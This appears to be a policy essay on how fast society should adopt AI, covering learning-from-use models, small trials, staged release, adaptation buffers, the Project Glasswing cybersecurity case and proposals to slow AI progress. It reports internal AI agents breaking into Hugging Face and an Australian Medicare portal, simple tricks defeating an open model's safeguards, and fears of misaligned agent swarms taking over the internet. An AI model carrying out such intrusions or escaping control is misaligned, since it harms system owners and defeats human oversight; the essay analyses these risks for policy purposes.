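Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepts the logic of this argument but doubts that people can learn much about AI without using it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he points out that researchers can test what a system does in a laboratory, but not how people will change their behaviour in response. A chatbot may discourage pupils by making homework easy to fake, or it may give them a patient tutor they never had. Which effect is larger depends on how teachers and pupils adjust, and they can't adjust until they have the chatbot. A new recommendation algorithm could likewise seem harmless in a short test and still change how a country argues about politics.

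Some developers have made the same argument. Sam Altman said in a 2025 interview that the risks were real but that the only way to address them properly was "to ship product and learn" (quoted by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, discussed below).

Gans divides the future into two periods and lets society choose the share *x* of the economy that uses AI in the first. If AI is harmful, the chance that people discover this by the second period is also *x*. If they discover nothing, the probability of harm falls from *μ* to

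*μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*].

If the fear starts at 20 per cent, a period in which half the economy uses AI without bad news reduces it to 11 per cent. Full use without bad news removes it, and a period without use leaves it at 20 per cent.

Gans finds that learning is a reason to adopt AI faster if society can stop using it when it turns out to be harmful. Even someone who expects slightly more harm than benefit in the first period may want full adoption, because using AI reveals whether to continue. If society can't stop, people who start out optimistic should hold back a little in case they have to live with a mistake, while those who start out mildly pessimistic should still adopt a little to learn whether AI is harmful.

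His argument concerns harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and damage to education, and does not settle what to do about human extinction. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by Economic Policy, the journal that published the study, reports his view that supporters of a pause need to say what people would learn during it. This is a fair demand, and Fisher and Hanemann's biologists show what an answer might look like.

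### One example under both assumptions

Suppose that using AI throughout an economy brings benefits of $100 billion a year. There is a 20 per cent chance that AI is harmful, in which case it also does $510 billion of damage a year. Partial use reduces the benefits and the damage in proportion. With full use, the expected damage is $102 billion a year, so the expected net loss is $2 billion a year.

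In a two-year example, society chooses how much to use AI each year. If AI is harmful, a signal may reveal this before the second choice, and stopping then saves $410 billion. If the signal has a 20 per cent chance of arriving when AI is harmful, it is worth $16.4 billion, because there is a 4 per cent chance overall that AI is harmful and the signal arrives. If no signal arrives, society becomes a little more optimistic, which can be enough to make full use worthwhile in the second year.

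First suppose that the signal has a 20 per cent chance of arriving whatever the level of use, and that society can stop using AI when it likes. If *x* is first-year use, the expected value of both years together, in billions of dollars, is −2*x* − 2 + 16.4. Waiting is the best choice, with an expected value of $14.4 billion. Full use in the first year would cost $2 billion and add nothing to what society learns.

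If the chance of a signal is 20 per cent multiplied by *x*, the value becomes −2*x* − 2 + 16.4*x*, which is highest at full use (*x* = 1), where it equals 12.4. If society waits, it learns nothing in the first year, so it never adopts and the value is zero.

If adoption is irreversible, any part of the economy that uses AI in the first year must also use it in the second, so a signal helps only the parts that haven't adopted. If the signal comes with time, the value is −2*x* − 2 + 16.4(1 − *x*), and waiting is still best. If it comes with use, the value is −2*x* − 2 + 16.4*x*(1 − *x*). Society then needs enough use to learn something, but must also keep enough of the economy out to benefit from what it learns. The best share to adopt in the first year is about 44 per cent, which is worth only $1.2 billion.

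The table also gives the best first-year use if the damage is $450 billion. In that case, a year of full use yields a small gain of $10 billion on average.

| Signal comes with | Can society stop? | Damage of $510 billion | Damage of $450 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| Use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Time | No | 0% | 0% |
| Use | No | 44% | 86% |

The source of the signal matters most when benefits and damage are nearly balanced. If the damage exceeds $600 billion, society should not adopt in either year under any of these assumptions, because one quiet year is not reassuring enough. If the damage is below about $430 billion, society should adopt fully and immediately in all four cases.

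A government that doesn't know whether it will learn from elapsed time or from use can compare the cost of each mistake. Suppose the damage is $510 billion. If the government can stop using AI, it loses $2 billion by adopting fully when it would have learned by waiting, and $12.4 billion by waiting when it would have learned only by use, so it should lean towards use. If it can't stop, it loses $1.2 billion by waiting mistakenly and $8.1 billion by adopting 44 per cent when it would have learned by waiting, so it should lean towards waiting. With damage of $450 billion, waiting mistakenly costs more than adopting mistakenly even when adoption is irreversible ($10.3 billion against $3.4 billion). Irreversibility alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to wait if the government thinks AI is probably a good bet.

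Adaptation can matter more than any of this. If better defences and remedies halved the damage from $510 billion to $255 billion, full adoption would be right in all four cases, and the signal would be worth only $6.2 billion. Gans makes a similar point about investments such as cybersecurity and unemployment support, which reduce the harm involved in learning from use but also leave less to learn about.

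### Trying a system on a few people first

Both versions of the example leave out the option of a small trial. If a small trial can produce the signal, society can learn from use without exposing everyone. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles conclude in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that when the risk is large and uncertain, a regulator should first limit a new system to a small group of users. After seeing the results, the regulator should either allow general release or order the developer to withdraw the system. When the expected harm is low enough, it should allow general release at once.

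Economists more often recommend making companies pay for the harm they cause. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this would work if developers and the regulator agreed about the risks. But developers and regulators often sincerely disagree, as leading researchers do. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about AI's dangers, while Yann LeCun has called such fears overblown. A developer who thinks a disaster is nearly impossible won't worry about paying for one. The regulator could charge for the expected harm in advance, but the right charge depends on what each developer privately believes. Developers could lower it by pretending to be more worried than they are. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

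The best size for a trial depends on how quickly information grows with the number of users. Guerreiro and colleagues suppose that *κ* users would be certain to produce useful information, and that a smaller number *n* has a chance of (*n*/*κ*)^*a* of doing so, where *a* is less than 1. The first users therefore teach more than later ones. The best number of users, up to *κ*, is

*n* = *κ*(*a*Λ*N*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *a*)),

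where *N* is the whole population and Λ is the expected future gain per household from the information, divided by the expected net cost of adding one user to the trial. For example, take a country of 10 million households where 100,000 users would be certain to produce the information, *a* is 0.5 and Λ is 0.005. The best trial has 6,250 users and a 25 per cent chance of teaching something. If the information becomes twice as valuable, the best trial grows to 25,000 users and its chance to 50 per cent.

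The earlier example would also change if a trial in 1 per cent of the economy could produce the full 20 per cent chance of a signal. When society can stop using AI, the trial would be worth about $14.4 billion, against $12.4 billion for full adoption. When it can't stop, the trial would be worth $14.2 billion, against $1.2 billion for adopting AI in 44 per cent of the economy. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) also recommends small experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. Economists who favour caution and those who favour speed may therefore disagree less in practice than their models suggest.

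Guerreiro and colleagues' example of such a trial is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos to selected organisations first. Trials have weaknesses even in theory. Some harms appear only after the trial ends, so a regulator may be right to withdraw a system that did little harm in testing if great uncertainty remains. A trial is also useful only if the system can be withdrawn. When a release can't be reversed, the regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' account can only allow or forbid it. This is too strict if the release is irreversible only for the trial users, as the last example shows, but it describes open-weight models well. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't take it back or stop them from copying it.

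### What the models leave out

All three models are about how fast to adopt a technology, and take its rate of improvement as given. Acemoglu and Lensman's result that faster improvement calls for slower adoption therefore doesn't prove that society should slow the improvement. A planner who controlled adoption perfectly might welcome faster improvement and wait longer before using the technology. No government has that much control, which makes slower improvement more attractive in practice than in the model.

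The distinction also weakens one use of Gans's argument. The 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gans presents his study partly as a response to that letter, but he describes its proposal as a pause on adoption. Schools and companies could have kept adopting GPT-4 and learning from it during the pause. If a developer replaces its model every twelve months instead of every six, and 500 million people use it throughout, each model accumulates 500 million user-years of exposure instead of 250 million. A slowdown in capability could therefore give society more learning from both elapsed time and use, as long as people didn't respond by using AI less.

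The models also assume that someone survives to act on the signal. In the example, the signal had value because society could avoid the second year's damage. If the first year's damage killed everyone, even a perfectly reliable signal would be worthless. People can still see smaller failures through use that resemble the fatal one, but this evidence comes from weaker systems and may be misleading.

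Years without a disaster may be less reassuring than the equation for *μ* implies. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a coming disaster is equally likely to arrive in any year. If a system could do serious harm only once it reached the capability of, say, year ten, the first ten years without a disaster would provide no evidence about the risk, and the probability should stay at 20 per cent instead of falling to 13. Use without incident would provide just as little evidence about a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to get away with something worse.

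Learning about one model from another poses a similar problem. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, considers two competing technologies whose dangers are unrelated. If each starts with a 20 per cent chance of being harmful and the whole economy uses the first without trouble, the chance falls to zero for the first and stays at 20 per cent for the second. If the economy is instead split equally between them, again without trouble, both chances fall to 11 per cent. Successive AI models are more closely related, since developers train them in similar ways. What schools learned about homework from the chatbots of 2024 probably still applies to those of 2026. But two years of safe use of a model that couldn't break into a well-defended network provide very little evidence about the safety of one that can.

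### Choosing between time, use and a trial

Elapsed time is most useful for learning about dangers that researchers can study without public use of a model. A model's ability to find weaknesses in software or help somebody make a biological weapon doesn't depend on how many people use it, so wide use adds little knowledge about these dangers and a great deal of risk. But the time helps only if researchers use it to study the dangers and keep their tests up to date with the models.

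A small trial is most informative about harms that are fairly common, appear quickly and affect people one at a time. If a companion chatbot made one user in a hundred seriously dependent on it within three months, a trial with 10,000 people would produce about 100 cases, and a comparison group would show how many would have happened anyway. The same trial would be almost useless for studying a harm that occurs once in a million user-years, because even over six months it would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of including a case.

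People can find such rare harms only through wide use, unless somebody predicts them. Finding them this way is tolerable if each case does limited harm and the developer can quickly change or withdraw the system, as it can with a model on its own servers. Wide use is also the main way to learn about effects on whole markets and communities. When one firm replaces its junior staff with AI, they may find work at another firm, so a trial in a few firms can't show what happens when all of them do it. A trial across entire towns would show more. But firms and workers are slow to reverse such changes, so the more cautious share in the example, which holds back part of the economy, makes more sense here than full adoption.

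Learning about delayed harms takes both time and use. If childhood use of AI impairs people's reasoning at 20, the best way to find out would be to follow a few thousand children who use it for a decade before most other children start. No school system or company has yet shown that much patience with AI.

If a harm would kill everyone, people would have to learn about it beforehand from laboratory work, theory and the failures of weaker systems, because neither wide use nor an ordinary trial could provide the decisive evidence. Extra time would help only to the extent that researchers used it to learn from these sources.

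## Whether restricted release and slow adoption give enough time

Society might gain time without slowing AI progress if new capabilities reach users and criminals slowly enough. OpenAI has long argued for releasing models to the public gradually. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wants people to make better use of the months before a dangerous capability spreads. Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor think that organisations absorb new technology slowly whatever AI companies do. Cybersecurity became a hard test of all three ideas in 2026, when AI models got much better at hacking within a few months.

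### Gradual public release

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake text. It released larger versions over the next nine months. When it published the largest in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI later made gradual release a general policy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks, and put regulation in place while the stakes are still fairly low. He added that the company would change course if the harms of deployment, such as helping malicious users, came to outweigh the benefits.

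In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to a belief it now considered outdated, that very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. The company argued that if AI improves continuously, people make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already gradual deployment.

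The two sides mean different things by "gradual". It can mean holding a model back until small groups have tried it, or releasing every model promptly so that none comes as a shock. These policies conflict when a new model is much more capable than the last. OpenAI has since partly returned to holding models back. It delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and by November it required a review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release.

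### Slow adoption by organisations

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them, each of which has its own speed limit. Before a hospital can use a new model that reads X-rays, somebody has to turn it into a product, connect it to the hospital's records, train the staff and satisfy a regulator. Electricity barely affected productivity for almost forty years after the first power stations opened, partly because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take decades to transform the economy too, which would leave time to adjust without drastic policies.

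Their argument fits the American surveys, in which many people had tried generative AI but few used it for much of their work. It also explains why a jump in capability doesn't produce an equal jump in unemployment.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the central claim that human and organisational change will set the pace, but their tone has changed. The 2025 essay rejected scenarios of sudden take-off and called superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. They now expect capability to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They plan to test for this regularly, although the first research papers that AI agents produced for them were firmly rejected by expert reviewers. They also put more weight on reforming institutions. They write that slowing the pace of change can provide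 valuable time, but object to people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

Slow adoption offers much less protection against misuse. In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. In cybersecurity, slow adoption may therefore delay defence more than attack. A criminal can download a new model right away, but to improve its defences, the hospital he attacks may need a budget, a supplier and a weekend when it can switch its systems off.

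### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) starts by pointing out that training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while matching any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip in a couple of years.

A government that wants to monitor the most advanced models can therefore concentrate on a few enormous data centres. But if it wants to keep terrorists from ever getting a model that could help them hack the power grid, it has to watch more computers every year. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. She concludes that permanent restriction would be invasive and ineffective.

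Toner instead proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Companies can extend it by keeping new models private for longer. Forecasters can also extend it by showing that a capability is coming before anyone has built it, so that preparation starts sooner. During the buffer, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, and developers could build the best models' abilities into ordinary defensive software. Against biological weapons, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

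Toner doesn't promise that this will work, because the buffer may be too short, or somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also doubts that society would cope well if several new threats arrived within a few years.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing created something close to an adaptation buffer. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software first. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) said the restriction sounded necessary.

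Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. The table gives the number of flaws rated high or critical at each stage by 22 May.

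| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The rows overlap imperfectly because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports. The bottleneck is that somebody has to reproduce each flaw, write it up, and design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

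Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and most reports were recent. It estimated that its scan had already found nearly 3,900 real and serious flaws. Maintainers would have had to patch about 265 a week to fix them all by the end of August. Companies working on their own code did better. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

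In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He may be right about that. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, but that the model's ability to exploit them was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for withholding details, because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but the secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking how well the project was going.

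Access then widened quickly. On 2 June the company invited about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Eighteen days before the release, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for it. For the nine weeks before the public release, only selected defenders had access to an Anthropic model of this class.

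### How long the head start lasted

Safeguards on a company's own servers can't stop somebody else from publishing a similar model without safeguards. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore limits how long any company's restraint can help.

| Estimate | Published | Abilities measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
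| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The two earlier estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings. The hacking estimate of October 2026 comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and concerns GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Raschka (2026) also found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as the best Chinese one.

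*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it seemed to be shrinking. The open models were also cheap. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $46 with the open Chinese model GLM-5.2, which got equally far. But AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps of April, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared.

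The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, between 16 and 21 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the American government also assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Barry's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, which suggests that it was somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview.

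Whether four to seven months is enough depends on how fast defenders act. Suppose half of the organisations still exposed to some attack fix the problem every month, every six months, or every two years. The table shows how many would be safe in each case when the buffer ends.

| Half of the rest act every | 4-month buffer | 6-month buffer | 12-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 94% | 98% | Almost 100% |
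| 6 months | 37% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 years | 11% | 16% | 29% |

A browser that updates itself belongs near the top row, and many hospitals and small water companies probably belong near the bottom. If so, the existing buffer is long enough for the browser, but doubling it would still leave most of those hospitals and water companies exposed. A longer buffer helps most for cases in the middle rows.

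Published fixes can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and the model produced working attacks on six successive versions of Firefox. It failed against Google's Chrome, though they spent about as much money on that attempt. They want companies to keep fixes private until users can install them, and to shorten the wait. Both browsers already update every week, much faster than the customers who left the flaw Slammer exploited open for six months.

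### The attacks of autumn 2026

Officials had expected the problem. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that most criminal groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and that AI-assisted research into software flaws would be the most important development. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could reserve such capabilities for well-meaning users.

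On 24 November the Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*).

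The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3 in August, but the evidence doesn't isolate its effect. The Japanese figure counts reports, and one flaw in a popular product can produce hundreds of them. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a victim often can't tell whether a person or an agent carried out the attack. Some attackers also had illicit access to closed models, so they didn't need an open one.

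The evidence that AI made familiar attacks cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it gave criminals new ones. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reported in mid-September that attackers were clearly using AI to improve scam messages and copy websites, but that nobody had yet seen an increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws. Attackers were still succeeding with flaws that were years old. In November, the Centre similarly described the attacks it had seen as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

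This is reassuring in one way, because the defences that organisations needed already existed. Security experts had told them for many years to install updates and require a second proof of identity at login. But it also suggests that they weren't short of time. They had sixteen months between the Centre's forecast and the start of the rise, and an organisation that had ignored this advice for ten years would probably have ignored it for another six months.

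So many critical flaws in widely used software were also announced in October that people in the industry called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, reconsidered his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos itself in April. He had argued that GLM-5.3 was about as dangerous as Mythos and that little had changed in its first month. By the end of October he was nervous about this view but largely stood by it. He expected a costly period of adjustment for the software industry, and noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

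But when GLM-5.3 was released, Mozilla, Microsoft and others had already been repairing their software with Mythos for four months. If Project Glasswing worked, the later release would do less damage, and the original fear would look exaggerated. We therefore can't tell from the autumn what an open release in April would have done. Given how many serious flaws the partners found, an April release would probably have been noticeably worse for the largest software products, but it might have made little difference to organisations that were breached through years-old flaws.

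### Systems that nobody released

All of this concerns people who get hold of a model and misuse it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, were being tested inside the company, and the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was also internal. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, cites the Hugging Face attack as proof that AI can carry out a complete intrusion without human direction. Both incidents could have happened even if the public had adopted AI at half the speed or not at all.

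Slow adoption would not have revealed the danger either. Users notice when a public chatbot misbehaves, and some complain or sue, but only the developer can watch an internal agent. Australia did not learn of the Medicare breach for 92 days.

Restricting a release may even add to this danger. While a company holds a model back, its staff usually keep testing and using it, often with fewer safeguards than customers would get. A company that spends six months longer preparing a model for the public may also spend six months longer running the unprepared version. Reviews before internal use, like those OpenAI has introduced, address this problem.

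### What the public loses when companies hold models back

Gradual public release was supposed to let people experience AI for themselves, but a restricted release gives very few people that experience. By June, about 200 organisations had been offered Mythos Preview. Schools, small hospitals and town councils, which had the weakest defences, mostly had to rely on what larger organisations reported. If people learn about harms only from use, as Gans assumes, restricting release delays that learning for most people.

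For hacking, the drawback of restricting release seems small. AISI and other testers could measure what Mythos could do without millions of people having it, and nine weeks is a short wait. Many of the people who maintain important software, who most needed experience with the model, had access. A larger trial group, especially one that included some hospitals, would have helped more than immediate release to everyone.

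Restricting release in the same way would be a mistake for a companion chatbot, because its effects appear mainly in ordinary use. If a developer limited one to 50 trusted partners for a year, the public would learn almost nothing about its effects.

### Buffers, permanent restriction and resilience

Toner's claim that buffers are more realistic than permanent restriction has held up well in cybersecurity. Keeping Mythos-like abilities from criminals permanently would have required the American government to control a Chinese company's releases as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic could create a short buffer by itself, within weeks and without any new law. But the buffer depended on Anthropic's goodwill, and the next company to develop such abilities has no obligation to create one.

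Kapoor and Narayanan broadly agree with Toner about permanent restriction and go further in their reply to Thompson. They argue that if holding models back delays their release by at most a few months, the urgent task is to build resilience. They accept that early access for defenders can help, but they worry about what governments would do to extend that delay. A government might license each release, then ban open-weight models, then restrict where researchers can move. They recall that the American government once treated encryption software as an arms export and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and later administrations undid those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

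The main precedent cited for openness is automated tools for finding software flaws. These tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. The comparison is less reassuring for the models of 2026 because the older tools mostly found flaws and left a skilled person to work out how to exploit them, whereas Mythos and GLM-5.3 can do both. Defenders in 2026 were also finding flaws faster than they could repair them, so they needed more than better tools for finding them.

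Resilience is also hard to put into practice, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. It needs money from legislators, cooperation between agencies, and action by thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities, and they don't think the American federal government is good at organising such things. A restriction needs only one order, so it is not obvious that resilience is more likely to happen.

Resilience does fail more gently than restriction. A single open release can end a restriction for everyone, but a hospital that requires a second proof of identity is safer even if no other hospital does, and it stays safer when the next model comes out. The Centre's verdict on the autumn attacks supports this, since the measures that would have stopped them also work against human hackers. Buffers and resilience also depend on each other. Glasswing's nine weeks would have been useless if nobody had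 repaired anything, and most of the repairs would have come later without the warning.

Neither idea was designed for AI systems that escape human control. Toner excludes that danger from her argument because people have long experience adapting to more powerful tools in the wrong hands, but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves. If the first system with a dangerous capability could cause a catastrophe from inside its developer's data centre, keeping it from the public would gain no time. People would have only as much time to prepare as an early forecast gave them before the developer built the system.

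## How much time the present proposals for slowing AI would buy

If AI capabilities grew more slowly, people would have more time to prepare, even for systems that nobody releases. A simple calculation shows roughly how much more.

Suppose that a kind of harm becomes visible once the best models reach capability *a*, and could be catastrophic once they reach *b*. If capability grows at a steady rate *g*, the adaptation window is

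(*b* − *a*)/*g*.

Halving *g* doubles the window between the first visible harm and the catastrophe. A delay before models reach *a* does not lengthen this window, because it postpones both events by the same amount.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, can serve as a rough measure of AI capability. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Nobody knows how many points separate AI that can cause a small harm from AI that can cause a catastrophic one of the same kind. If the gap were 28 points, which is purely an assumption, society would have two years at that rate to learn from the small harm.

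Progress has probably sped up since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, but the estimate is still rough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times, and gets only 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. METR thinks AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain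 the acceleration.

| Pace compared with the earlier trend | Points a year | Window for a 28-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 | 24 months |
| 1.4 times (METR, all developers) | 20 | 17 months |
| Twice (METR, Anthropic) | 28 | 12 months |
| 3 times (METR's high figure) | 42 | 8 months |

The table may overstate the change, because Epoch AI's trend includes the months since October 2025 and so already reflects some of the acceleration. But if METR is right, halving Anthropic's current pace would only restore the pace of 2024 and 2025, when most institutions were already behind.

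### Slower growth compared with a pause

Two policies can produce windows of the same length, but people can still learn different things under each. Suppose capability grows by 28 points a year unless somebody slows it, and developers release a new generation of models every 7 points, so four generations cover the 28-point gap.

| | Months with 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
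| No slowdown | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 months |
| Half the pace | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 months |
| 12-month pause during the 1st generation | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 24 months |
| 12-month pause before the harm is visible | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 months |

A pause suits people who have seen enough of a harm and need time to finish something slow, such as a law. But it gives them no experience with later generations, which arrive as fast as before once the pause ends. Halving the pace is better if each generation fails in new ways, because testers, schools and courts get six months with each one. The pause in the last row would allow some work to start before anybody gets hurt, but people who respond only to visible harm would gain nothing from it.

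The growth rate is also unlikely to stay constant. AI systems do a growing share of the research that improves them, a feedback loop known as *recursive self-improvement*, so *g* may rise with capability. If *g* doubled between *a* and *b*, the 12-month window would shrink to less than nine months. Most of the lost time would come from the second half of the gap, when the systems are more dangerous. A policy that halved the growth rate at every level of capability would still double this shorter window, to about 17 months.

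Some researchers expect much faster growth than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. If Cotra and Christiano are right, most of the small harms that people will see have already happened.

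### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave this feedback loop and the attack on Hugging Face as his two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as their own employees. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei hoped that slowing progress might provide "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability levels.

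Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a possible law. Its most specific element is a speed limit that would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent models from building their successors without any human understanding of the process. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

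Among other voluntary steps, Anthropic will also try out a shorter wait of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It has delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay.

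Unlike a simple delay, a waiting period restricts only research use, so the developer could sell a model to the public before its own researchers used it to build the next one. Society would benefit because customers would then discover some of the model's faults before those faults could affect its successors. The rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, unless it also covered testing.

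### The modelled delays

A waiting period delays a developer by much less than its full length, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model would let them work 20 per cent faster. In a 60-day wait, they do work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so they lose only 10 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose 30 days.

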